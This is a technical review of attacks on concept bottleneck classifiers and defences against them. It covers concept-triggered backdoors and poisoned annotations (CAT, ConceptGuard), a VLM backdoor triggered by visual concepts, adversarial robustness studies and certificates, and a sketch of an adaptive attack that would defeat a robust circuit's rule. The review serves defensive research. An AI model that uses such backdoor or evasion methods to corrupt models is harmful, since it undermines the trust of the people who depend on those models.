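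CAT doesn't choose its trigger concepts for how easily they can be shown in an image. On birds it sets every trigger concept to 1, which could require two incompatible bill shapes on the same bird. On the AwA animal dataset it could pick "eats meat", which an attacker can't paint onto an animal. The attacker could restrict the choice to visible, compatible attributes, but this would probably lower the success rate. A fruit's appearance is easier to change than a wild bird's, and CAT reached 85% on the LAD fruit dataset with only five concepts.

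There is some evidence that natural triggers work in other kinds of model. *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers* (2025) describes a backdoor in vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. The backdoor activates when the picture contains a chosen visual concept, and both concrete and abstract concepts worked as triggers on photographs from Flickr. The result shows that a network can learn such a trigger, but it gives no success rate for a CBM because these models have no bottleneck of named concepts.

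Lai and colleagues tested neither natural nor staged triggers. A first test would need no new photographs. They could poison a model with a small trigger, select the test images whose annotations already contain it, and compare how often the poisoned model and a clean one assign those images to the target class. If the poisoned model did so more often, it would mean that unaltered photographs can activate the backdoor.

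## Are concept bottleneck models easier or harder to fool than ordinary classifiers?

Published studies seem to disagree about whether concept bottleneck models (CBMs) are easier to fool than ordinary classifiers. In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found that CBMs withstood attacks better than matching ordinary networks, and they recommended CBMs for security-sensitive uses. But Sinha and colleagues found that an attacker could easily falsify the concepts, and Sridhar calls standard CBMs highly vulnerable.

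The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Rasheed and colleagues counted wrong labels, whereas Sinha and colleagues counted false concepts when the label stayed the same. A CBM can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and an ordinary classifier has no named concepts to falsify. Sridhar attacked the label but did not test an ordinary classifier for comparison. Only two of these studies compare how easily the label changes in CBMs and ordinary classifiers. Rasheed and colleagues attacked the pixels, and Zhang and colleagues made their changes inside an image generator.

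### Attacks on the pixels

Rasheed and colleagues used ConceptMNIST and the CUB bird images with 112 concepts. For the birds, g is Inception V3, a standard image network, and f is a single linear layer. The ordinary network has the same architecture as the CBM, including the narrow layer where the CBM has its concepts, but it trains on the labels alone. Since both models have the narrow layer, the comparison tests only the effect of teaching that layer named concepts.

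The attack was projected gradient descent with full access to the model's weights. On digits, the models had similar accuracy without an attack. At perturbation budgets above 0.1, the sequential CBM's accuracy was 2.15 percentage points higher than the joint CBM's and 3.67 points higher than the ordinary network's.

On birds, the ordinary network was the most accurate without an attack and at attack budgets of 0.0005 to 0.001. At 0.005, the sequential CBM was 9.03 points more accurate than the joint one and 10.7 points more accurate than the ordinary network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is too small to store in an 8-bit image, at about a quarter of the smallest step. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one step, so the sequential model's lead is the more relevant result.

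The joint CBM beat the ordinary network by less than 2 points at that budget. Its concept loss had a weight of only 0.01, so it may have behaved much like an ordinary network. The sequential model's protection seems to come from training g without the label loss.

Rasheed and colleagues offer two mathematical explanations, and neither works. They measure vulnerability by the length of the gradient of the output with respect to the image. By the chain rule, this gradient is the product of the gradients of g, which maps the image to concepts, and f, which maps concepts to the output. They argue that g filters out irrelevant detail, so the product must be smaller in a CBM. But the chain rule applies equally to an ordinary network and doesn't imply that the CBM's product is smaller. If g is very sensitive to a few pixels, the product can be large even with few concepts.

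Their other explanation is that the concept layer discards information an attacker could exploit. They measure the discarded information as

ΔI = H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the image X is known, and C stands for the concepts. But g computes the concepts from the image, so someone who has the image learns nothing more from them. The two terms are equal and ΔI is zero for every CBM, however much its concept layer discards.

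Rasheed and colleagues also tested whether adding concepts makes the models more robust. They started with digit models whose concepts only named the digit, then added concepts such as curved lines, closed loops and points where lines cross. The ordinary network always had the lowest accuracy under attack. The joint CBM's accuracy was about as low with up to three added concepts, rose above the sequential CBM's at four, and then fluctuated. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that some concepts are more robust than others. But the digit determines every added concept, so none of them gives f new information about the label. They don't describe any repeated training runs, so the fluctuations may be due to chance.

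### Was the attack strong enough?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. Rasheed and colleagues don't say how many steps their attack took or whether they restarted it from several random points. They ran two other attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, but only on adversarially trained models.

Weak gradients could make a CBM look more robust than it is. Concept layers often end in a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. At an output of c, its slope is c × (1 − c), which is 0.09 at 0.9 but only 0.0001 at 0.9999. Suppose the toy hawk model reports a dark wing at 0.9 and a hooked bill at 0.9999. The wing's weight is 2 and the bill's is 3, so the gradient reaches the attacker with these strengths:

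- through the wing, 2 × 0.09 = 0.18;
- through the bill, 3 × 0.0001 = 0.0003.

The attack therefore works almost entirely on the wing. But erasing the wing leaves a score of 1.5, which still gives a hawk, and a short attack may run out of steps before it makes any progress on the bill. Concept training pushes values towards 0 and 1, while ordinary training doesn't do this to a network's middle layer, so this problem could affect attacks on the CBM more. Rasheed and colleagues don't state whether their concept layers use a sigmoid.

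Their digit models have another possible source of weak gradients. According to the description, the final layer replaces every negative score with zero. When a rival digit's score is negative, its gradient is therefore zero, and the attacker can't use it to raise the score. The ordinary network has the same final layer, so this may hide weaknesses in both models, though not necessarily to the same degree.

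Earlier studies reported that information bottleneck models resist attacks well. They have no named concepts, but their training penalises the middle layer for keeping information about the image, and Rasheed and colleagues appeal to the same principle. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) retested information bottleneck models with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On handwritten digits, the models kept more than 10% accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every image a uniform grey, which should reduce the models to guessing, so the attack had clearly missed better perturbations. At a budget of 0.2, restarting projected gradient descent from more random points drove accuracy to zero.

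On small colour photographs, some of the undefended ordinary networks seemed to beat a published adversarially trained network, which had 45.8% accuracy under attack. A stronger set of attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. The best information bottleneck model kept 15.8% accuracy, so the technique may have helped somewhat, but results varied a lot between training runs.

*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists several simple checks for this problem: an attack with many steps should do more damage than a one-step attack, an attacker with the weights should do better than one without them, and an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to chance or below. Rasheed and colleagues don't report a one-step attack or an attack without the weights for the normally trained models. Passing the checks wouldn't rule out the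 problem either, since *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that passes them and still owes its apparent robustness to weak gradients.

The sequential CBM's 10.7-point lead on birds may be real, since nobody has shown that a stronger attack removes it. But a lead of that size, measured under one loosely described attack, is weak evidence for using CBMs as a security measure.

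### Changing the image through a generator

Zhang and colleagues set out to explain the conflicting findings. Their image generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Partway through, they insert a layer that represents named concepts, which allows two kinds of change:

- Latent noise changes the random numbers slightly, and anything in the picture may shift a little.
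- A concept flip switches a chosen number of randomly selected concepts from present to absent or the reverse, before the generator finishes the picture.

They then give the same altered picture to a ResNet-50 and to a post-hoc CBM built on the same ResNet-50. Generated pictures have no true label, so they keep only those on which both models agree and take the shared answer as the reference. They use three measures:

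- The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose label changes.
- The concept flip rate is the average number of the generator's concepts that change state. For deliberate flips, it is simply the number flipped.
- Decision function sensitivity is the average distance that the CBM's own concept vector moves.

The table gives the prediction flip rates on birds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally stable.

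| Change | ResNet-50 | CBM | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise of 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| Latent noise of 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise of 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| Latent noise of 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
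| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The CBM changes its label more often in every row, though never by more than 5 points. Before correction, all nine p-values are below the usual 0.05 threshold. Running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, so Zhang and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 9, the next by 8 and so on. After correction, only the difference for five flipped concepts stays below 0.05.

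Even that result comes from only one pair of trained models. The tests use five random sets of 200 pictures, drawn from the same pool and possibly overlapping. They indicate whether the difference would hold for other pictures from this generator, but not whether it would reappear if someone trained both models again.

The difference between the models is also small next to the flip rates. One flipped concept changes the ResNet's label on 43% of pictures, although the ResNet has no concept layer. Some of these changes may be correct. If the generator changes a bird's wing colour and beak, the new picture may show another species, and a good classifier should then change its label. The flip rate includes these changes as failures, and nobody checked what the altered pictures show.

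The latent noise results also fit the earlier finding that how far the CBM's concept vector moves matters more than how many concepts flip. Noise of 0.5 flips about 3.2 of the generator's concepts on average, but it moves the vector farther than five direct flips do (4.08 compared with 3.61) and changes more labels.

The ResNet and the CBM show almost no difference on RIVAL-10, the easier dataset. Even the strongest latent noise changes only about 0.02% of labels for both models. Flipping 10 of the 18 concepts changes 6.22% of labels for the ResNet and 6.13% for the CBM.

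### What can a certificate guarantee?

Testing a model on random changes to its input shows how it usually behaves, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input, gives a guarantee that holds even in the worst case. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The certified radius is a distance within which the winning label provably stays the same.

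For latent noise with standard deviation σ, the radius is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.1, 90% of the copies come out as "hawk" and 10% as "crane". Φ⁻¹ is 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%, so

R = 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128.

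Moving the input by a distance r shifts either position by at most r/σ. The two labels can't tie until each position has shifted by 1.28, which requires moving the input by at least 0.128.

Concept flips need a different calculation, because a concept is either flipped or not. Suppose each copy flips every concept with probability 0.2, and "hawk" again beats "crane" by 90% to 10%. An attacker now flips the hooked bill:

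1. Before the attack, the bill is in its original state in 80% of the copies and in the opposite state in 20%.
2. In the worst case, all the votes for "crane" come from copies with the opposite state. They make up half of that group.
3. The attack swaps the sizes of the groups, so copies with the opposite state are now 80% of the total.
4. Half of them vote "crane", which gives 40%. "Hawk" keeps 60% and still wins.

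The label is therefore certified against any single flip. For two flips, the same reasoning guarantees "hawk" only 30% of the votes, so the certified radius is 1.

Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 copies of each picture and cautious estimates of the vote shares, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. On birds, the ResNet has a larger average latent radius than the CBM at every noise level. At σ = 0.1, its average is 0.103 and the CBM's is 0.092. Smoothing at this noise level preserves the reference label on 81.7% of pictures for the ResNet and 77.2% for the CBM.

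On birds, the ResNet has hardly more protection against concept flips than the CBM, with both average certified radii below 0.01 of a concept. The smoothed models still give the reference label on every picture when each of the 15 concepts flips with probability 0.05, but this is a mild test because 46% of the copies have no flipped concept. A label can also win a majority of the copies without a large enough margin to certify the prediction.

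On RIVAL-10, both models have almost the same latent radius, about 0.246 at σ = 0.1, but this doesn't show that they are equally robust. Even when all 1,000 copies agree, the cautious estimate of the winning prediction's share is only about 0.994, which limits the radius to roughly 2.5 × σ. Both models have reached that limit, so telling them apart would take more copies or a harder task.

### Optimised attacks give a different order

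Zhang and colleagues also searched for harmful changes with a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. They applied it to either the latent code or the generator's concept values, which it could move by small amounts instead of flipping. The table shows how often the bird models kept the reference label.

| What the attack changes | Budget | ResNet-50 | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
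| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Concept values | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The CBM resists latent attacks better and concept attacks worse. However, the 3-point gap in the last row is small if the test used 200 pictures, as the other experiments did. Smoothing raises all eight figures but doesn't change the order of the models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck dampens latent changes but gives attackers a new interface. The results don't support the second claim, because the attacked concept values belong to the generator, not the CBM, and both classifiers receive only the finished picture. A better reading is that this CBM reacts more strongly when a picture's attributes change.

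Random latent noise changes the CBM's label more often than the ResNet's, but an optimised latent search changes it less often. The CBM may be less robust on average and more robust in the worst case. However, the same pattern would appear if the CBM's gradients guided the search poorly, which is also the main doubt about the pixel attacks. Zhang and colleagues used only one attack here and describe it as a stress test, not a direct comparison. A simple check would be to run the search on the ResNet and give the resulting images to the CBM. If they fooled the CBM more often than the search run on the CBM itself did, its apparent advantage would be an artefact of a weak search.

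### Similar classes and extra concepts

Zhang and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. Similar classes made both the ResNet and the CBM less stable. With ten similar classes added and latent noise of 0.5, the ResNet changed its label on 9.9% of pictures and the CBM on 7.4%. They conclude that concept bottlenecks are especially helpful when classes are similar, provided the concepts are well chosen.

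Two of their own results count against this. The CBM does slightly worse on the 200 bird species, which are very similar to one another. The order also reversed on the same 20 classes when they replaced the ResNet-50 with a DenseNet-161, another standard image network. The DenseNet changed its label on 9.1% of pictures, and the CBM built on it did so on 12.2%. With ten concepts flipped, the figures were 14.1% and 22.2%. The choice of underlying network seems to matter at least as much as the similarity of the classes.

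Adding concepts doesn't consistently help either. A language model proposed additional concepts for the original ten classes, and the table shows how often the label changed when ten concepts flipped.

| Number of concepts | ResNet-50 | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

With 18 or 27 concepts, the differences are well within the variation between sets of pictures. With 36, the CBM is slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the extra concepts are redundant, so flipping them does no harm, while others are correlated and make the CBM less stable.

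The ResNet column suggests that most of the movement occurs simply because adding concepts changes the attack as well as the model. The ResNet doesn't use concepts, yet its flip rate rises and falls with the CBM's. Adding concepts changes the generator's concept layer, and therefore how flipping a concept changes the picture. Ten flips also alter more than half of 18 concepts but little more than a quarter of 36.

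Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a model whose explanations compare parts of an image with learned examples. On birds, its label changed more often than the ResNet's in all four tests. Under the stronger latent noise, for example, it changed on 44.0% of pictures, compared with 39.2% for the ResNet. So the small disadvantage on birds isn't unique to concept layers.

### Which comparisons are settled?

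A concept layer does not always make the label harder to change. The bird CBM's label was no harder to change than an ordinary classifier's under random changes, and the same was true of the DenseNet-based CBM on similar classes. On those classes, however, the ResNet-based CBM was more stable than its ordinary counterpart. Whether a CBM has an advantage therefore depends on the type of change, the classes and the underlying network.

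It is still unclear whether a normally trained CBM resists pixel attacks better than an ordinary network. The generator experiments include no pixel attack and use a different kind of CBM, so they can't confirm or refute the result of Rasheed and colleagues. A post-hoc CBM uses the ordinary network's own image features, so the two models probably share most of their weaknesses. The advantage in the pixel study was largest for the sequential CBM, which learns its features from the concepts.

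The bird generator also has only 15 concepts, compared with 112 in the pixel study. Generated pictures may also put a CBM at a disadvantage. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested CBMs on 38,400 synthetic bird images with substituted attributes and found that they struggled to identify the correct concepts. A model that misreads such pictures from the start may behave differently on photographs.

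A decisive test would repeat the bird comparison on real photographs, with several training runs of each model. It would need many random restarts, at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, and perturbations transferred between the models in both directions. It should also let the attacker target the concept scores before the sigmoid, where the gradients don't fade. If the sequential CBM kept a lead of around 10 points under all these conditions, that would be strong evidence that its advantage is real.

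## Which training methods make the concepts harder to attack?

Adversarial training makes concepts harder to falsify, at least for the attacks researchers have tried. It trains the model to give the right answer on images altered to fool it. The benefit depends on what the training attack targets. Sinha and colleagues alter images so that the concept predictor g gets the concepts wrong, while Rasheed and colleagues alter them so that the model gets the label wrong. Chen and Zhao instead change the label predictor to tolerate false concepts.

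### Robust Concept Learning

Robust Concept Learning (RCL), the defence of Sinha and colleagues, repeats these steps for every batch of training images:

1. Take an image x with its annotated concepts and measure g's concept loss.
2. Change every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases this loss, and repeat several times. Call the result x̃.
3. Measure the concept loss on x̃, still using the original annotations. This is the adversarial loss.
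4. Adjust the model to reduce γ × label loss + λ × concept loss + α × adversarial loss.

Suppose a photograph shows a dark wing, the concept predictor g gives that concept a value of 0.95, and the perturbation lowers it to 0.3. The wing is still dark, so the annotation stays at 1, and the usual loss for this concept rises from −ln 0.95 = 0.05 to −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Training on the perturbed photograph then pushes the value back up.

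(In the appendix, the pseudocode computes the adversarial loss from the label instead of the concepts. The description here follows the main text. Neither gives the perturbation budget used in training.)

Sinha and colleagues combine RCL with a hybrid schedule. For the first half of training, they freeze f and train only g. They then train the whole model at a lower learning rate. They aim to learn the concepts without interference from the label, as in sequential training, while still letting the label loss improve accuracy later.

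The table compares models with and without RCL on the attacks described earlier. A higher Jaccard similarity means that the attack changed fewer concepts.

| Attack and measure | Dataset | Joint | Hybrid | Joint + RCL | Hybrid + RCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: targeted concepts removed | ConceptMNIST | 67% | 51% | 22% | 18% |
| | CUB | 66% | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| | OAI | 62% | 54% | 5% | 1% |
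| Introduction: new concepts, as a share of the original number | ConceptMNIST | 114% | 102% | 18% | 13% |
| | CUB | 33% | 31% | 13% | 23% |
| Confounding: Jaccard similarity | ConceptMNIST | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| | CUB | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Confounding: average change per concept | OAI | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.0058 | 0.0019 |

RCL helps in every row, and most of the improvement comes from the perturbed images, not the schedule. On birds, the hybrid schedule alone lowers erasure only from 66% to 59%, and plain sequential training does slightly better, at 56%. Sinha and colleagues give no results for RCL with sequential training, so it's unknown whether the second half of the hybrid schedule helps the defence.

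The defended bird model is still fairly easy to attack. After one perturbation from the confounding attack, it keeps 61% of its original concepts, compared with 31% for the undefended joint model.

Among the models trained with RCL, joint training beats the hybrid schedule only for introduction on birds, and that result may be an error. The hybrid model's introduction rate is 12% at a budget of 0.4 and 14% at 0.5 in a separate test of larger budgets. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the rate at 0.2 should not be as high as 23%. The results at 0.2 in that test are 7% introduced and 61% retained, the same as the model's figures for confounding, so at least one of these entries is probably in the wrong place.

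Stronger concept supervision alone probably explains little of RCL's gain on birds. RCL does give g much stronger concept supervision as well as harder images, because the adversarial loss has a weight of 1, while the ordinary concept loss in the joint model has a weight of only 0.001. But sequential training also supervises g fully, and its erasure rate is still 56%.

### What the defence costs on ordinary images

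Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of models with and without RCL as similar. That is true of the digits but not of the birds:

| Error without an attack | Joint | Sequential | Hybrid | Joint + RCL | Hybrid + RCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptMNIST, label | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| ConceptMNIST, concepts | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| CUB, label | 19% | 24% | 21% | 27% | 28% |
| CUB, concepts | 13% | 7% | 11% | 19% | 18% |
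| OAI, label (typical error in the grade) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OAI, concepts (typical error) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

With 112 bird concepts, an error of 18% means the defended model gets about 20 concepts wrong per photograph, compared with about 8 for the undefended sequential model. It makes these extra errors even when nobody attacks it, so it would be a poor choice for a bird guide that nobody has a reason to attack. The defense looks better for the knee model, whose concept error falls slightly and whose grades become only somewhat less accurate.

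RCL also relies on correct annotations. If an attacker has poisoned them, RCL trains g to reproduce the false annotations even on perturbed images, so it cannot replace a poisoning defence such as ConceptGuard.

### Adversarial training on the label

Rasheed and colleagues used the more common form of adversarial training. They perturbed each image to increase the label loss, then trained on a mixture of original and perturbed images. They applied this to the same sequential, joint and ordinary models as in their earlier comparison.

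The ordinary network gained the most from adversarial training. On birds, it had trailed the sequential CBM by 10.7 percentage points at an attack budget of 0.005. Afterward, it led the CBMs by about 9 points and was also more robust at budgets it hadn't trained on. On digits, it gained only a slight lead, and the joint CBM was sometimes more robust at larger budgets.

The models were also tested against two attacks not used in training, DeepFool and the attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. On birds, the ordinary network did best against both. On digits, the joint CBM usually did best against Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the sequential CBM did best against DeepFool at budgets above 0.1.

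Rasheed and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network adapts more easily because it isn't tied to a fixed set of concepts. A CBM has to keep its middle layer close to the annotations while it learns to resist the attack. Another possible reason is specific to sequential training. If the perturbed images are introduced only when f is trained, f has to recover the right label from concepts that g has already got wrong. They don't describe when the perturbed images are introduced. For future work, they propose adversarial training aimed at the concepts, which RCL already does.

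They report only label accuracy, so their results don't show how adversarial training affected the concepts' reliability. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025), which studies a related kind of model, warns that adversarial retraining for the label may destroy concept outputs attached to an existing network. It suggests freezing the layers that lead to the concepts, or retraining the concept outputs as well.

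A later study with the same short title, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), measured concept quality on German traffic signs before and after adversarial retraining. It used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls when a model misses true concepts or reports false ones. After retraining with projected gradient descent, the average score fell in four of five networks, from 0.83 to 0.43 in the worst case, and rose from 0.77 to 0.84 in the fifth. The scores varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Concept quality might fall less in a CBM, because it predicts the label from the concepts and its training can keep penalising concept errors.

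### A label predictor that tolerates false attributes

The model that Chen and Zhao set out to protect, a neural probabilistic circuit, differs from a standard CBM in both stages. Its g predicts attributes with several possible values, such as colour, and gives a probability for each value. In place of a linear layer, its f is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents how likely each combination of attributes and class is. The two parts train separately. The probability of class y is

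Σ (probability of the attribute combination, given the image) × (probability of y, given that combination),

summed over all possible combinations.

Suppose a sign is red, round and has a slash, and g gives all three concepts a probability of 1. An attacker shifts 90% of the colour probability from red to blue. The training data had no round blue signs with a slash, so the circuit's output for one is unreliable. Say the circuit gives "no entry" 100% for the red sign, but for the blue one gives "no entry" 30% and "priority road" 70%. The total for "no entry" is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the model outputs "priority road".

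The robust version uses the same two trained parts but combines them differently. It assigns an unusual combination to a class if it is within r changes of one of that class's typical combinations. It adds up the probability of all the combinations assigned to each class, then multiplies each total by what the circuit predicts for that class's typical combinations, adds the results and rescales them to sum to 1. If r is 1, the round red sign and the round blue sign both count towards "no entry", so their combined probability is still 1 and the label doesn't change.

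The attacker in this study has full access to g and perturbs the image to make one or more chosen attributes wrong. Chen and Zhao tested four datasets, and the defence costs almost nothing on ordinary images:

| Dataset | Attributes | r | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, original circuit | Accuracy, robust circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 (sum of three digits) | 3 | 1 | 99.02% | 99.32% | 99.37% |
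| MNIST-Add5 (sum of five digits) | 5 | 2 | 99.37% | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| CelebA-Syn (generated faces) | 8 | 1 | 99.83% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| GTSRB-Sub (traffic signs) | 4 | 1 | 99.42% | 99.57% | 99.49% |

On MNIST-Add5, an attack on one digit with a budget of 0.11 cuts the original circuit's accuracy to below 40%, while the robust version stays above 80%. The two versions share the same g and the same circuit, so they can be compared directly. The standard CBM does worse than both, but its parts are trained jointly rather than separately, so the circuit may account for only part of that gap.

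On the faces, the robust rule makes almost no difference. On the traffic signs, its advantage over a standard CBM shrinks as the budget grows, because an attack on one attribute also disrupts others. For instance, all diamond-shaped signs in the data are white, so g may use the shape to recognise the colour. Adversarially training g on randomly chosen attributes reduced this disruption and made both circuits more robust.

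The datasets suit the method unusually well. Three digits can form 1,000 combinations, but Chen and Zhao use only ten, chosen so that any two differ in all three digits. Some classes in the original traffic-sign dataset differ in only one attribute, which makes r zero, so the method could tolerate no errors. Chen and Zhao therefore merged the classes into four broad groups. Many bird species would pose the same problem as the original traffic-sign classes.

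Increasing r artificially doesn't solve the problem. At r = 5 on MNIST-Add5, every combination counts towards every class, so the image no longer affects the answer, which makes the model perfectly robust but useless. Its accuracy is 29.9% with or without an attack. A model that always answered "26" would score about the same, because three of the ten allowed combinations add up to 26.

### What does the circuit's guarantee cover?

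Chen and Zhao prove that the robust circuit's prediction stays the same if the attack leaves the total probability assigned to each class unchanged. The proof explains why the method works, but it doesn't give a limit on how many attributes a small change to the image can falsify.

The circuit's guarantee is weaker than a certificate from randomized smoothing because it gives no radius for an image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a single counterexample within the certified radius would refute a certificate. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) combines smoothing with a denoising network to keep concepts stable.

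A second theorem is meant to show that the robust rule is better than the original one. It assumes that g satisfies differential privacy, which here means that an attack within the budget can change each attribute probability by at most a factor of e^ε. With K attributes, let

B = e^(Kε) − 1.

Chen and Zhao show that the robust circuit's class probabilities can shift by at most B. For the original circuit, they give a limit of B × (number of attribute combinations) / 2, which is far larger when there are many attributes. They acknowledge that the larger limit only suggests that the original circuit is less robust, since the actual shift could still be small.

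The limit for the original circuit can also be made much lower. Under the same assumption, a combination's probability p can change by at most B × p. The probabilities add up to 1, so the changes add up to at most B, and the theorem's measure of shift is half that sum, which gives a limit of B/2. This is lower than the robust circuit's limit, so only the experiments support the robust rule.

### Protecting the concepts or the label

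Under the strongest attacks on the digit datasets, g gets the attacked digit wrong almost every time, but the robust circuit usually still gets the sum right. Users are therefore well protected if they need only the sum, but not if they also read the predicted digits.

A defence that kept the concept vector completely fixed would also protect the label, because the vector is f's only input. RCL doesn't keep it fixed, and small changes in the vector can change the label even if no concept crosses the 0.5 threshold. Sinha and colleagues don't report how often an ordinary label attack succeeds against their defended models.

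| Defence | Meant to protect | Concepts under attack | Label under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCL (Sinha and colleagues) | Concepts | Fewer become false | Not reported |
| Adversarial training on the label (Rasheed and colleagues) | Label | Not reported | Improves, most of all in ordinary networks |
| Robust circuit (Chen and Zhao) | Label | Attacked attribute almost always wrong | Improves clearly on digits |

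A hospital that wants doctors to act on the concepts should therefore start with RCL. It could add a tolerant label predictor, but only if the classes differ in enough attributes.

### Has anyone attacked these defences with knowledge of how they work?

A defence may stop existing attacks only because their designers didn't know about it. Adaptive attacks avoid this problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines them as attacks designed after a defence is complete, by people who know how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that running even the best standard attacks with their default settings is not enough to test a defence.

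Many defences for ordinary classifiers have later been broken. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers broke seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen more, although their designers had tried to test them against attacks tailored to each defence. Adversarial training has held up better, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

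None of the defences for concept models discussed here has been tested against a thorough adaptive attack. RCL comes closest, because Sinha and colleagues computed their perturbations on the defended models. But they report no attack redesigned for RCL, and some results suggest that their attacks were too weak. On the knee X-rays, doubling the budget left the erasure rate at 1%. On birds, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any photograph a uniform grey, yet the attack erased only 36% of the targeted concepts, compared with 99% without the defence. In some cases there may be no perturbation that works, since the attacker also has to preserve the label. Attacks with larger steps and random restarts would help to show which failures were due to a weak attack.

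Rasheed and colleagues tested three standard attacks and reported each one separately. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting a model as correct on an image only if every attack fails. If one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30, its accuracy is 60% and 70% against the separate attacks, but only 30% against an attacker who can try both. The only image-level evidence for SPECTRA is Sridhar's two examples.

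The attacks on the robust circuit are designed only to make attributes wrong and don't take its new rule into account. On MNIST-Add3, the allowed combinations include (6, 3, 7) and (9, 6, 8), and r is 1. If an attack turns (6, 3, 7) into (2, 1, 7), two digits are wrong, but the result isn't within one change of any allowed combination. The rule therefore excludes it, and the prediction depends on the probability of the other combinations, which may still favour the right sum. An attacker who knew the rule would aim for (9, 6, 7) instead. That also takes two wrong digits, but it is one change from (9, 6, 8), so the model would output 23 instead of 16.

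Such an attack would be easy to build. The rule consists of sums and products, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the final label through the whole model and use projected gradient descent to find the most useful attributes to falsify.

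## Can a model be trained safely on poisoned annotations?

Robust Concept Learning needs correct annotations, so it can't help a developer whose training data may be poisoned. ConceptGuard, proposed in *Guarding the Gate* by the same research team as CAT, is a defence for developers who have to use such data without knowing which examples are poisoned. It divides the concepts among several models, so that a trigger hidden in a few concepts can mislead only some of the models, and combines their predictions by vote.

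### Splitting the concepts into groups

ConceptGuard works in four steps:

1. It rewrites each concept name as ordinary text. The bird attribute "has_bill_shape::dagger" becomes "Bill shape is dagger". For the AwA animals, GPT-4 expands "meat" into a sentence about the animal's diet.
2. A text encoder turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts phrases with similar numbers into m groups.
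3. For each group, the developer trains a separate CBM on all the images and labels, but with only that group's concepts.
4. Each model votes on a new image, and the label with the most votes wins. In a tie, the label with the lowest class number wins.

Suppose the three groups contain wing, bill and tail concepts, and the trigger for "hawk" is a forked, spotted tail. The attacker writes those two values into the annotations of some sparrows and labels them "hawk". Only the tail model is trained on concepts that contain the trigger. When the trigger later appears on a sparrow, the tail model votes "hawk" but the wing and bill models vote "sparrow", so the majority prediction is "sparrow".

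The result can change if the trigger combines a spotted tail with a spotted wing. Two models now each receive part of the trigger, and if both learn to respond to their part, "hawk" wins.

### How much the defence helps

The table shows results on birds with 5% of the training examples poisoned and a 20-concept trigger aimed at class 0. Lai and colleagues present the figures for three to six groups as a prototype in their 2026 paper, but *Guarding the Gate* reported the same success rates in 2024, so the figures come from a single experiment.

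| Groups | Accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy, CAT | Clean accuracy, CAT+ | ASR, CAT | ASR, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.7% | 78.0% | 78.7% | 44.7% | 89.7% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 30.8% | 42.8% |
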